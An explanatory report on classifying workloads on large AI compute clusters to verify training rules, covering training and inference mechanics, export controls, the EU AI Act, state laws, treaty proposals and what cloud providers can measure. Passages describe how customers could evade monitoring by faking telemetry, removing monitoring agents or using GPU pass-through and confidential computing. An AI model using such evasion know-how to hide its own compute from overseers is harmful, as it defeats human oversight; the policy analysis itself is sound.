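# Classifying Workloads on Large Compute Clusters to Verify AI Rules

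## What the problem is and what runs on a large cluster

Workload classification means working out what kind of computing job is running on a set of machines without reading the job's code or data. It matters for AI policy because some laws and proposed agreements apply only to one kind of job, usually training very large models. Whoever applies such a rule has to tell training apart from other work the same machines can do, such as answering users' questions with a finished model, running a physics simulation or rendering a film.

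Suppose a customer rents 4,000 AI chips from a cloud company for three months and says the chips will run a chatbot. That may well be true, since a popular chatbot needs a lot of hardware, but the same rental would also be enough to train a large model. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, took about three months to train on 3,360 older chips, according to *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial from the chip-design conference Hot Chips.

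The cloud company cannot settle this by looking at the customer's data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that such companies open customers' data only with permission, or when they must to keep the cluster healthy or comply with a law. They do have billing records, and they can measure things like power draw and network traffic. The question is whether any of this could show that the customer is training a model after all.

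Heim and colleagues thought that it probably could, and the idea of giving this task to cloud companies took shape in their March 2024 paper. They proposed four roles for "compute providers", firms that make computing hardware available for AI work, whether to outside customers or to their own developers. The roles are much like those banks already perform under money-laundering law. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would retain basic information about who used how much hardware. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether a job matches the customer's declaration of what it is. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off access for customers who break the rules.

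The paper also distinguished two tasks that are easy to confuse. Workload classification identifies what kind of job ran, and compute accounting estimates how many arithmetic operations it used. In the example, 4,000 chips over three months limit how many operations the customer can have performed. If that maximum is below the threshold for a rule, the provider does not need to find out what the job was. If it is above the threshold, the customer could have used the same number of operations to train one large model, train several small ones or run a busy chatbot, and only classification can distinguish these cases.

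### The machines

The basic unit of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for fast parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. A cluster is a group of servers that can work on the same job.

In NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for the DGX SuperPOD, a ready-made AI cluster, each server holds four GPUs and each rack holds 18 servers. A very fast network called NVLink joins the 72 GPUs inside a rack, and another network, InfiniBand, joins the racks at 400 gigabits per second per connection. Storage traffic and internet access use a separate Ethernet network. Eight racks need about 1.2 megawatts, and the design extends to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs or more. The customer with 4,000 chips would occupy about 56 racks.

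The "east-west" network connects a cluster's accelerators to each other, and the "north-south" network connects them to storage and the rest of the data centre. Both terms come up often in the literature on verification because a job leaves different traces on each network.

Customers who rent at this scale usually buy infrastructure as a service, in which they control the machines remotely and the provider manages the building, power and network. Sometimes the provider runs its own software layer, a hypervisor, between the customer and the hardware. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the server and the provider controls only the network around it. This difference affects how much the provider can measure from inside the machine.

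### One training step and one chatbot request

A neural network is a series of layers, and the main work in each layer is multiplication by a large table of numbers. These numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them by repeating one cycle, the training step, a great many times:

1. In the forward pass, a batch of text runs through the layers and the network produces predictions. The program measures how wrong they are.
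2. In the backward pass, the program works from the last layer back to the first and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. These results are the gradients.
3. The accelerators exchange gradients. In a large cluster many copies of the model each process a different share of the data, so they have to pool their results in an operation called AllReduce before they can all make the same change.
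4. In the weight update, the optimiser (the part of the program that applies the gradients) changes every weight, and the next step begins.

For Megatron-Turing NLG, a full step took 44 seconds on 3,360 GPUs and 60 seconds on 2,240, by Hot Chips' figures.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains why. Suppose that N tokens (words or pieces of words) pass through a layer whose weights form a table of P rows and M columns. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication, which takes 2NPM floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit used in most training thresholds). The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size. One computes how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other computes how it depends on the layer's inputs.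 The program needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4NPM FLOP, and the two passes together take 6NPM. Since the layer has P times M weights, training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running the finished model takes two.

The first layer is an exception to this ratio. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted operations in a simple network and found that the first layer needs as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass, because there is no earlier layer to pass gradients to. In the other layers the backward pass needed twice as many, so the first layer has little effect on the overall ratio in a deep network.

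The weight update takes far less computation than the forward and backward passes. By Epoch AI's count, a simple optimiser performs about two operations per weight at each step. With a batch of four million tokens, the forward and backward passes together perform about 24 million operations per weight. But the update also reads and rewrites every weight, which causes a burst of memory activity quite unlike the multiplication before it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update makes training particularly recognisable in a GPU's power draw.

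Inference, which means using a finished model, involves none of this. When a user sends a chatbot a question, the model starts with a stage called prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another forward pass, which reads the weights and the cache again.

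Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generation usually leaves them waiting for data, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* estimates that on one Google chip, the TPU v5e, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck at about 240 tokens processed together. One long prompt easily exceeds that number, but generation does so only if the chip is answering about 240 requests at once, which is hard to arrange outside bulk processing.

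The same chapter compares the memory needed to train and to serve Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights. Training it might take 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 for the optimiser's records and around 2,500 for intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Serving it takes 26 gigabytes for the weights, plus 6.7 for the cache of each 8,192-token conversation.

Training has a backward pass, which inference lacks, and it updates the weights repeatedly, for example once a minute for three months. A chatbot provider also overwrites weights, but only when it loads a new model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the backward pass's extra arithmetic as a physical constraint on hiding training, because it consumes energy no matter what the software looks like.

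The factor of two is of limited use to an observer outside the job, who does not know how many tokens went through the model and so cannot see the ratio directly. A chip that processes long prompts all day also works hard and steadily, so heavy use alone does not indicate training. The observer may be able to detect training's repeating pattern of heavy computation, an exchange of gradients and an update. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and fine-tuning, the later training of an existing model on less data, both use this same step, so an observer has to tell them apart mostly by scale.

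Accelerators also run jobs that don't involve neural networks. Rahman and Tajdari's test collection includes Fourier transforms, simulations of many bodies moving under mutual forces, cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering and video processing. Rules on AI training don't cover these jobs, but a classifier still has to recognise them so that it doesn't mistake a film studio's rendering, for example, for model training.

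### Who is watching whom

A provider monitoring its tenant is in a fairly strong position. The provider owns the machines, and in Rahman and Tajdari's account the tenant controls only its own programs, not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The tenant can affect the provider's measurements only by changing how its job behaves.

An outside verifier is in a much weaker position, because the party under scrutiny owns the cluster and controls all its software, including the software that reports the readings. The verifier might be a domestic regulator or a body set up under a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party under scrutiny the Prover, which can be a company or a government, and the other side the Verifier. It covers computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, including both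 whether the declared uses of those chips comply with the rules and whether there are undeclared uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the narrower check that matters most here, which is whether chips are doing permitted work, such as inference on existing models, and not large-scale training.

Rahman and Tajdari use telemetry, the readings that machines report about themselves. Their results hold against the hardware's owner only if a protected mechanism on the chips stops the owner from switching off or faking the readings. Other researchers measure from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe to measure the current that a single GPU drew. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the uplink that connects a data centre's clusters to the internet.

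Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that classifying workloads from measures such as power consumption would be difficult against a well-resourced state, but perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to code. Gargiulo and Kulp have since separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This is encouraging, but they measured one chip at a time, and nobody had disguised the jobs.

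Many leading AI developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their compute provider. The provider then has little reason to report its own developers, and Heim and colleagues call for additional outside scrutiny. Such a cluster is part of the harder problem, even where the law treats its owner as a provider.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss training or wrongly flag other work as training. Its detection rate is the share of training it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other work it flags.

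Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are training and 900 are not. The classifier flags 95 of the training jobs and 27 of the others. Its detection rate is 95 out of 100, or 95%, and its false-alarm rate is 27 out of 900, or 3%. Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of all jobs classified correctly, which here is 96.8%. Accuracy can mislead when training is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 jobs were training, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate despite missing all 10.

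In Rahman and Tajdari's baseline test, which covered nine GPU models and no disguised jobs, their classifier detected 98.9% of training jobs and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and the user sets the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more training but raises more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for a hidden training run to prefer a low threshold, and a provider to set a higher one to avoid accusing legitimate customers. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice because of the consequences that can follow when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

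## Which kinds of work the rules need to tell apart

How much a wrong flag matters depends on the rule the provider is applying. Some rules cover anyone who rents enough hardware, so a provider can apply them without knowing what ran. Others cover only training, sometimes only above a certain size or for customers from certain countries, and under those a chatbot mistaken for training could expose its owner to a regulator's scrutiny. Most attempts to impose such duties on cloud companies have come from the United States. The European Union, California and New York regulate model developers instead, but a provider's records could help check what those developers declare.

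### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It created reporting duties for developers, cluster owners and cloud companies, and each duty required different information.

Developers had to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order did not specify whether later fine-tuning counted towards the total.

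Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform, in theory, 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. The report did not depend on what the cluster was doing, so an owner could have filled it in from purchase orders.

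The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies. US providers would have to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks, as Heim and Egan (2023) explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. The initial definition again set the threshold at 10^26 operations. To comply, a provider would have had to know that the customer was foreign, that the job was training, and roughly how many operations it took.

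The department published its proposal in January 2024. Providers would have had 15 days to report a transaction that resulted, or could result, in such a training run. They would also have had to report an ordinary rental that turned into one because the customer's plans changed. If "could result" is read broadly, a provider would have had to report a foreign company with enough chips to train a very large model even while the company was serving a chatbot, so the provider would not have needed to classify the workload. On a narrower reading, the provider would have needed some sign of training. The department left the exact technical conditions to later rules and set no separate figure for fine-tuning.

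Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these duties to domestic customers. They also pointed out that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act came with practical ways to catch violations, such as random spot checks. The question soon became moot in the United States when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, while the Commerce Department's plan was still a proposal.

California's legislature had meanwhile borrowed the order's definition of a cluster for SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required anyone operating such a cluster to record the identity and business purpose of any customer, domestic or foreign, that used enough computing to train a "covered model", and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep those records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general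 on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

The amount of computing would have triggered most of these duties, whatever the customer did with it. The exception was the duty to assess the customer's intentions, which an operator could have met by asking the customer and writing down the answer. Workload classification would have been a way to check later whether that answer was true.

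### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has since become the main source of US rules on cloud access. In 2023 its controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them by the hour. Heim and Egan thought a total ban on renting would be a mistake. They argued that a government loses control of a chip once it is sold, whereas a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. They preferred identity checks for customers above a threshold, and some monitoring below it because a customer might split one large job between several providers.

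The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models as well as on chips. The control on weights began at 10^26 training operations, and Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that any later fine-tuning counted towards that figure. Developers who built on a model with published weights could add up to 10^25 operations of training, or 10% of the training operations if that was higher, before the control applied. To check this, a provider would have had to distinguish fine-tuning from pre-training and know which model the customer had started from.

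In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement about cloud access, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) summarises. Suppliers were to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company used their chips to train AI models for businesses with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The concern was that the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. The warning covered training as a class of work, without setting a threshold or distinguishing pre-training from fine-tuning.

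BIS's next steps in 2026 concerned who the customer was. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its own users, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere.

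### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS then regulated renting directly. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says in an entry for November 16 that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre's operator may also need a licence after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that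 chips already installed can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to restricted companies. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at 758 H100s, or five racks of the newer GB200 system. This limit is far below the executive order's definition of a large cluster, which is roughly 100,000 H100s.

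This figure describes how fast the hardware could run, whereas 10^26 operations describes how much work it has done. If the 4,000 chips rented by the customer in the previous section were H100s, their combined speed would be more than five times the limit. With a Chinese customer and a data centre in Malaysia, the operator would need a licence even if every chip was running the promised chatbot.

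The seller must also be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. The operator has to know who its customers are, who owns them and how many chips each can use, but it doesn't have to classify their workloads. Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the rules, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a single pool.

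However, one exemption depends on the class of workload. No licence is necessary if the data centre provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social networks use these systems to rank products or posts. The exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

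This distinction is awkward for a classifier because recommender systems are often neural networks too, and their owners train them and then run them, so separating training from inference would not show whether the exemption applies. The operator would need to distinguish a network that ranks videos from one that writes text. The system must also be "exclusively used" for recommendation, so a single check at the start of the contract would not be enough. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer that needs authorisation, so an operator relying on the exemption would want to know if the customer's work changed during the contract.

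The other complication is work done for someone else. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads the rule as covering a customer from an unrestricted country who trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in training one, or supplies one to it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement similarly. If a Singaporean firm trained a model in Thailand for a client in Shenzhen, power readings might reveal the training, but identifying the client would require contracts and ownership records.

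The rule does not apply to computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. It therefore does not require a US provider to report a Chinese customer's large training run. The 2024 proposal was meant to cover this case.

The rule's legal basis is also in some doubt. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule. The Remote Access Security Act would supply that authority by letting BIS regulate remote access, and it would leave the bureau to decide which kinds of work to cover. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, but it still needed the approval of the Senate and the president, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional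 push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists it among the chip bills that lawmakers were still pushing in early December.

### Laws that put the duty on developers

The EU's AI Act calls a company that develops a model its "provider". This section calls such companies "developers" to avoid confusion with cloud providers.

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the training reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

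The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which means using a model to write text for later training. Generating synthetic data is inference, so a cloud provider that correctly identified every training job and added them up could still arrive at a total smaller than the law's.

The 4,000-chip customer shows why the size of the threshold also matters. In three months at full speed, 4,000 H100s could perform at most about 3 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold, so the provider would have to classify the work, but the rental is too small to reach 10^26 on its own. The customer could have done the rest of the training somewhere else.

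Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company fine-tuning it would have to use nearly 1.3 × 10^25 before taking on a developer's duties. The Commission accepted that few modifications would currently reach the one-third threshold.

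If the company cannot find the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. To check this, a cloud company would need to know whether the job was fine-tuning, how large it was and which model it started from. Telemetry may help with the first two, but the customer would probably have to name the original model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish certain information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 omits the duties for cluster operators that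 were in SB 1047.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes a huge open model does not become a frontier developer, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, enough computing to reach the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered smaller models made by "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its definitions into line with California's, including how it counts fine-tuning.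 Its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Neither state's law requires cloud providers to report anything. If a regulator asked a provider for help, the hardest part might be deciding which jobs to add together. A developer may pre-train a model in one data centre, fine-tune it in another six months later and run dozens of unrelated experiments in between. The laws count compute by model, but providers keep records by customer. Classifying the jobs would let a provider exclude inference, apart from the synthetic-data problem in Europe, but would not show which model each remaining job was for.

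Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises a more basic objection. Laws on advanced AI largely assume that models become more capable through ever larger pre-training, but companies have been turning to other methods, such as letting a model "reason" for longer when it answers a question. That extra reasoning is inference, and none of these thresholds counts it when an ordinary user asks the question. This is a serious objection to the laws, because a provider could identify every training run correctly and still miss some of what makes a model more capable. However, it concerns where legislators should set the thresholds, and a provider can only check workloads against the existing ones.

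### Agreements and promises that allow some work to continue

Proposals for international agreements depend much more heavily on classification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit training but let people keep using existing models. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10^23 operations. Countries would have to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

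With limits this low, the total amount of computation can rarely rule out a violation. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the limit for a new model. The customer with 4,000 H100s could reach the limit in three days. Almost every commercial data centre would be big enough to break the treaty, so the Verifier would have to determine what the chips were doing for as long as the treaty lasted.

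The separate ceiling for further training makes workloads harder to classify. Suppose a cluster has performed 5 × 10^23 operations of training. This is allowed, under monitoring, if the cluster was pre-training a new model, but forbidden if it was fine-tuning an old one. The training step and the number of operations are the same in both cases, so neither can be used to tell them apart.

Scher and Thiergart had considered a similar limit on large training runs a year earlier. They used the size of pre-training as a proxy for danger and expected that future agreements might have to cover later training or inference as well. Restricting the connections between groups of chips could allow inference without classifying every job. They give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's text but not the gradients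 of a large training run, so the Verifier would mainly have to inspect the cabling.

Companies have also made their own promises. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

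This commitment is worded in terms of workload class, but size matters just as much for verifying it. Smaller-scale research presumably includes many training runs, so an observer could not verify the commitment only by separating training from inference. The observer would have to look for one very large pre-training run and establish that it had not started.

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently do this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that no outsider saw the original date and that none will see the day pre-training begins. But it accepts that something probably moved, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

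The same essay contains a promise that, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although it may use it for safety research. No workload classifier could check this, because both kinds of research can involve the same model on the same chips and differ in what the researchers are trying to achieve.

Rules based on a model's abilities raise a similar problem. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels but lack matching safety measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also defines pacing by when developers build AI above a specified capability level. Applying such a rule would require testing the models. A provider's measurements could at most show that there was a training run under way large enough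 to warrant a test.

### Matching the rules to the distinctions

Two of the rules in the table depend on an amount of computing capacity and not on class: the executive order's report on clusters and the basic limit in the November 2026 rule. To apply that limit, the operator must also know who the customer is. SB 1047's identity checks and record keeping would have worked the same way, starting at enough computing to train a covered model. The other rules with a threshold depend on class, although a low enough total can still rule out a violation. The Remote Access Security Act is not in the table because it sets neither a threshold nor a class.

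| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Fine-tuning | What a provider would have to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Revoked January 2025 | 10^20 operations per second, network above 100 Gbit/s | Not relevant | Nothing; capacity is enough |
| Executive Order 14110, models | Revoked January 2025 | Training above 10^26 operations | Not specified | Training from other work |
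| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Not final when the order was revoked | Foreign customer's large training run | No separate figure | Training from other work; foreign from domestic customers |
| SB 1047, cluster operators | Vetoed September 2024 | Enough computing to train a covered model | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Nothing for identity checks; training from other work to check stated intentions |
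| AI Diffusion Rule, model weights | Rescinded November 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations | Counted, with an allowance for models built on published weights | Training from other work; fine-tuning from pre-training |
| BIS policy statement, May 2025 | Guidance | Training for companies from China or other embargoed countries | Not distinguished from other training | Training from other work; on whose behalf |
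| BIS remote-access rule | In force since November 19, 2026 | More than 12 million units of processing performance for restricted companies | Not relevant | Nothing for the basic limit; recommender systems from generative ones for the exemption |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | More than 10^25 operations in total | Counted, as is synthetic data | Training and synthetic-data generation from other inference |
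| EU guidelines on modified models | In use since 2025 | Modification above one third of the original computing | Is the trigger | Fine-tuning from pre-training; which model it started from |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations | Counted | Training from other work |
| RAISE Act | Signed; applies from January 2027 | Training above 10^26 operations | Counted | Training from other work |
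| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Proposal | Training above 10^24 operations | Separate ceiling of 10^23 | Training from inference; further training from pre-training |
| Anthropic's delay | Voluntary, until at least January 2027 | Pre-training of the next model | Not mentioned | One large pre-training run from smaller research runs |

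## What a provider can see of a customer's job

To tell training from other work, a provider must rely on what it already knows about the customer or can measure without looking inside the job. To list this information, Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack) and held six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

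Six interviews is a small sample, and providers may have changed their practices since, but published research supports the general picture. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have described how they collect and analyse readings from their clusters, and Google and Alibaba have released some of the data.

### Five layers of information

The inventory runs from the customer's identity to the code and data of the job itself.

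| Layer | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | How hard is it for a customer to alter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Customers can fake much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, at least at some providers | Possible, but likely to make the job less efficient |
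| Server-level readings | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | At some providers | Possible, but likely to make the job less efficient |
| Code and data | Program, training data, training settings | No | Unclear |

Identity records include names, tax identifiers, login locations and devices, and sometimes government identity documents. A provider needs them for rules like the November 2026 one, which depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, but they don't show what a job is. A dishonest customer can fake many of these details, and AI-generated documents may make that easier. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a high-risk customer or its ultimate owner. Doing this for everyone who rents a server would be far too expensive, but very few customers rent enough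 chips to train one of the largest models.

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, because they are based on how the provider allocates its own machines. A customer cannot use 4,000 chips unless the provider assigns them, and the provider charges for them by periods ranging from seconds to months. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable for oversight today. Their main weakness, in Ansari's view, is that they cover only one provider and leave out any chips in the customer's own data centre.

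Providers take cluster-level and server-level readings to keep machines healthy and to tune their services. Accelerator readings help with classification because cores tend to be constantly busy during training, while their use usually varies during inference. Heim and colleagues list power and network readings in general as "already collected" in their main table, but add in their appendix that only some providers collect them.

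A customer can change a job's power draw and network traffic only by changing how the job runs. Heim and colleagues expected such changes to make the job substantially less efficient, which they thought might deter many customers when a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars, but they did not test either claim.

Accelerators can also count operations by numerical precision (how many bits the chip uses for each number). AI work commonly uses fewer bits than scientific simulation, so the count helps separate the two. It helps less in telling training from inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume training needs higher precision.

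The most direct sign of training would be repeated changes to the model's weights. A provider might detect these without reading the weights, by observing whether the program keeps writing to the memory that holds them. The customer could hardly avoid these writes, since efficient training has to update weights in memory. Heim and colleagues judged this measurement impossible with the tools of early 2024, and Scher and Thiergart thought it might take up to three years to develop.

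A provider could answer most questions about a job by inspecting the customer's code and data, but providers do not normally do this. They typically audit any access by their own employees, checking when it happened and whether it was authorised.

### How the type of service changes the view

Many cloud customers rent virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but are shares of a physical server. The provider's hypervisor divides up the server, so the provider can see how much processor time, memory and storage each customer uses. In a bare-metal rental, the provider has no hypervisor to measure from. It can still meter the network and the power, but Heim and colleagues rate readings from the accelerators as difficult to collect.

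For AI work, the difference between these services can be smaller than it looks. Monitoring software usually gets an accelerator's utilisation from its driver, the program that lets the operating system control the chip. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation for the cluster-management tool Omnia, describes taking these readings from the driver on each server every ten seconds. But a provider may assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine (called pass-through). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that only the driver inside that virtual machine can then access the GPUs. The customer runs that driver, even though the provider runs the hypervisor.

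The provider could ask the customer to install a monitoring agent, such as the one in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which gathers GPU readings on enrolled machines. A customer with something to hide could remove the agent or feed it false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator can fake or replay such software readings. Rahman and Tajdari use these readings in their classifier, but they assume that the tenant controls only its own programs, which would not be true with pass-through.

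A provider may be able to bypass the customer's software. Servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which technicians use to repair and update the machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it normally gives access to a GPU's temperature and its performance counters, which tally events inside the chip. A provider that kept exclusive access to this controller could probably obtain some readings even from a bare-metal server.

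The provider can see much more on managed platforms, where it runs most of the software and the customer may supply only a dataset or a model. If the customer uses the provider's fine-tuning tool, the provider knows that the job is fine-tuning. But some managed platforms let customers run almost any program, and there the provider has to rely on measurements again. Heim and colleagues count these flexible platforms as compute providers but exclude services that only offer access to a finished model.

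The company with 4,000 chips would probably rent whole machines under its own control, where the provider sees least from inside the server.

### What confidential computing hides

Providers have long been able to encrypt customers' data in storage and on the network. But while a program is using the data, someone who controls the hypervisor could in principle read it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor runs the customer's virtual machine inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected area whose memory the hypervisor cannot read.

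NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the process:

1. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware carries NVIDIA's signature.
2. The GPU and the driver in the customer's virtual machine agree on an encryption key.
3. The GPU supplies an attestation, a signed statement about its own state. The customer should check this before running anything.
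4. The customer's programs run, and the hardware or driver encrypts all data that passes between the main processor and the GPU.

The protection also removes some of the provider's measurements. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA turns off the GPU's hardware performance counters, presumably including those that count operations by numerical precision, because an outsider could use them to infer what the chip is doing. NVIDIA also limits the baseboard management controller to anonymous information about the card's health, so the provider can no longer use it to get other measurements without going through the customer's software. A development mode leaves the counters on, but according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in this mode fails attestation, so a provider could not secretly use it on a customer who checks the attestation.

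The provider can still see coarser signals, because it assigns the chips, carries the network traffic and supplies the electricity. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that the provider could cut off a customer's network or power. A meter outside the machine should also work as before.

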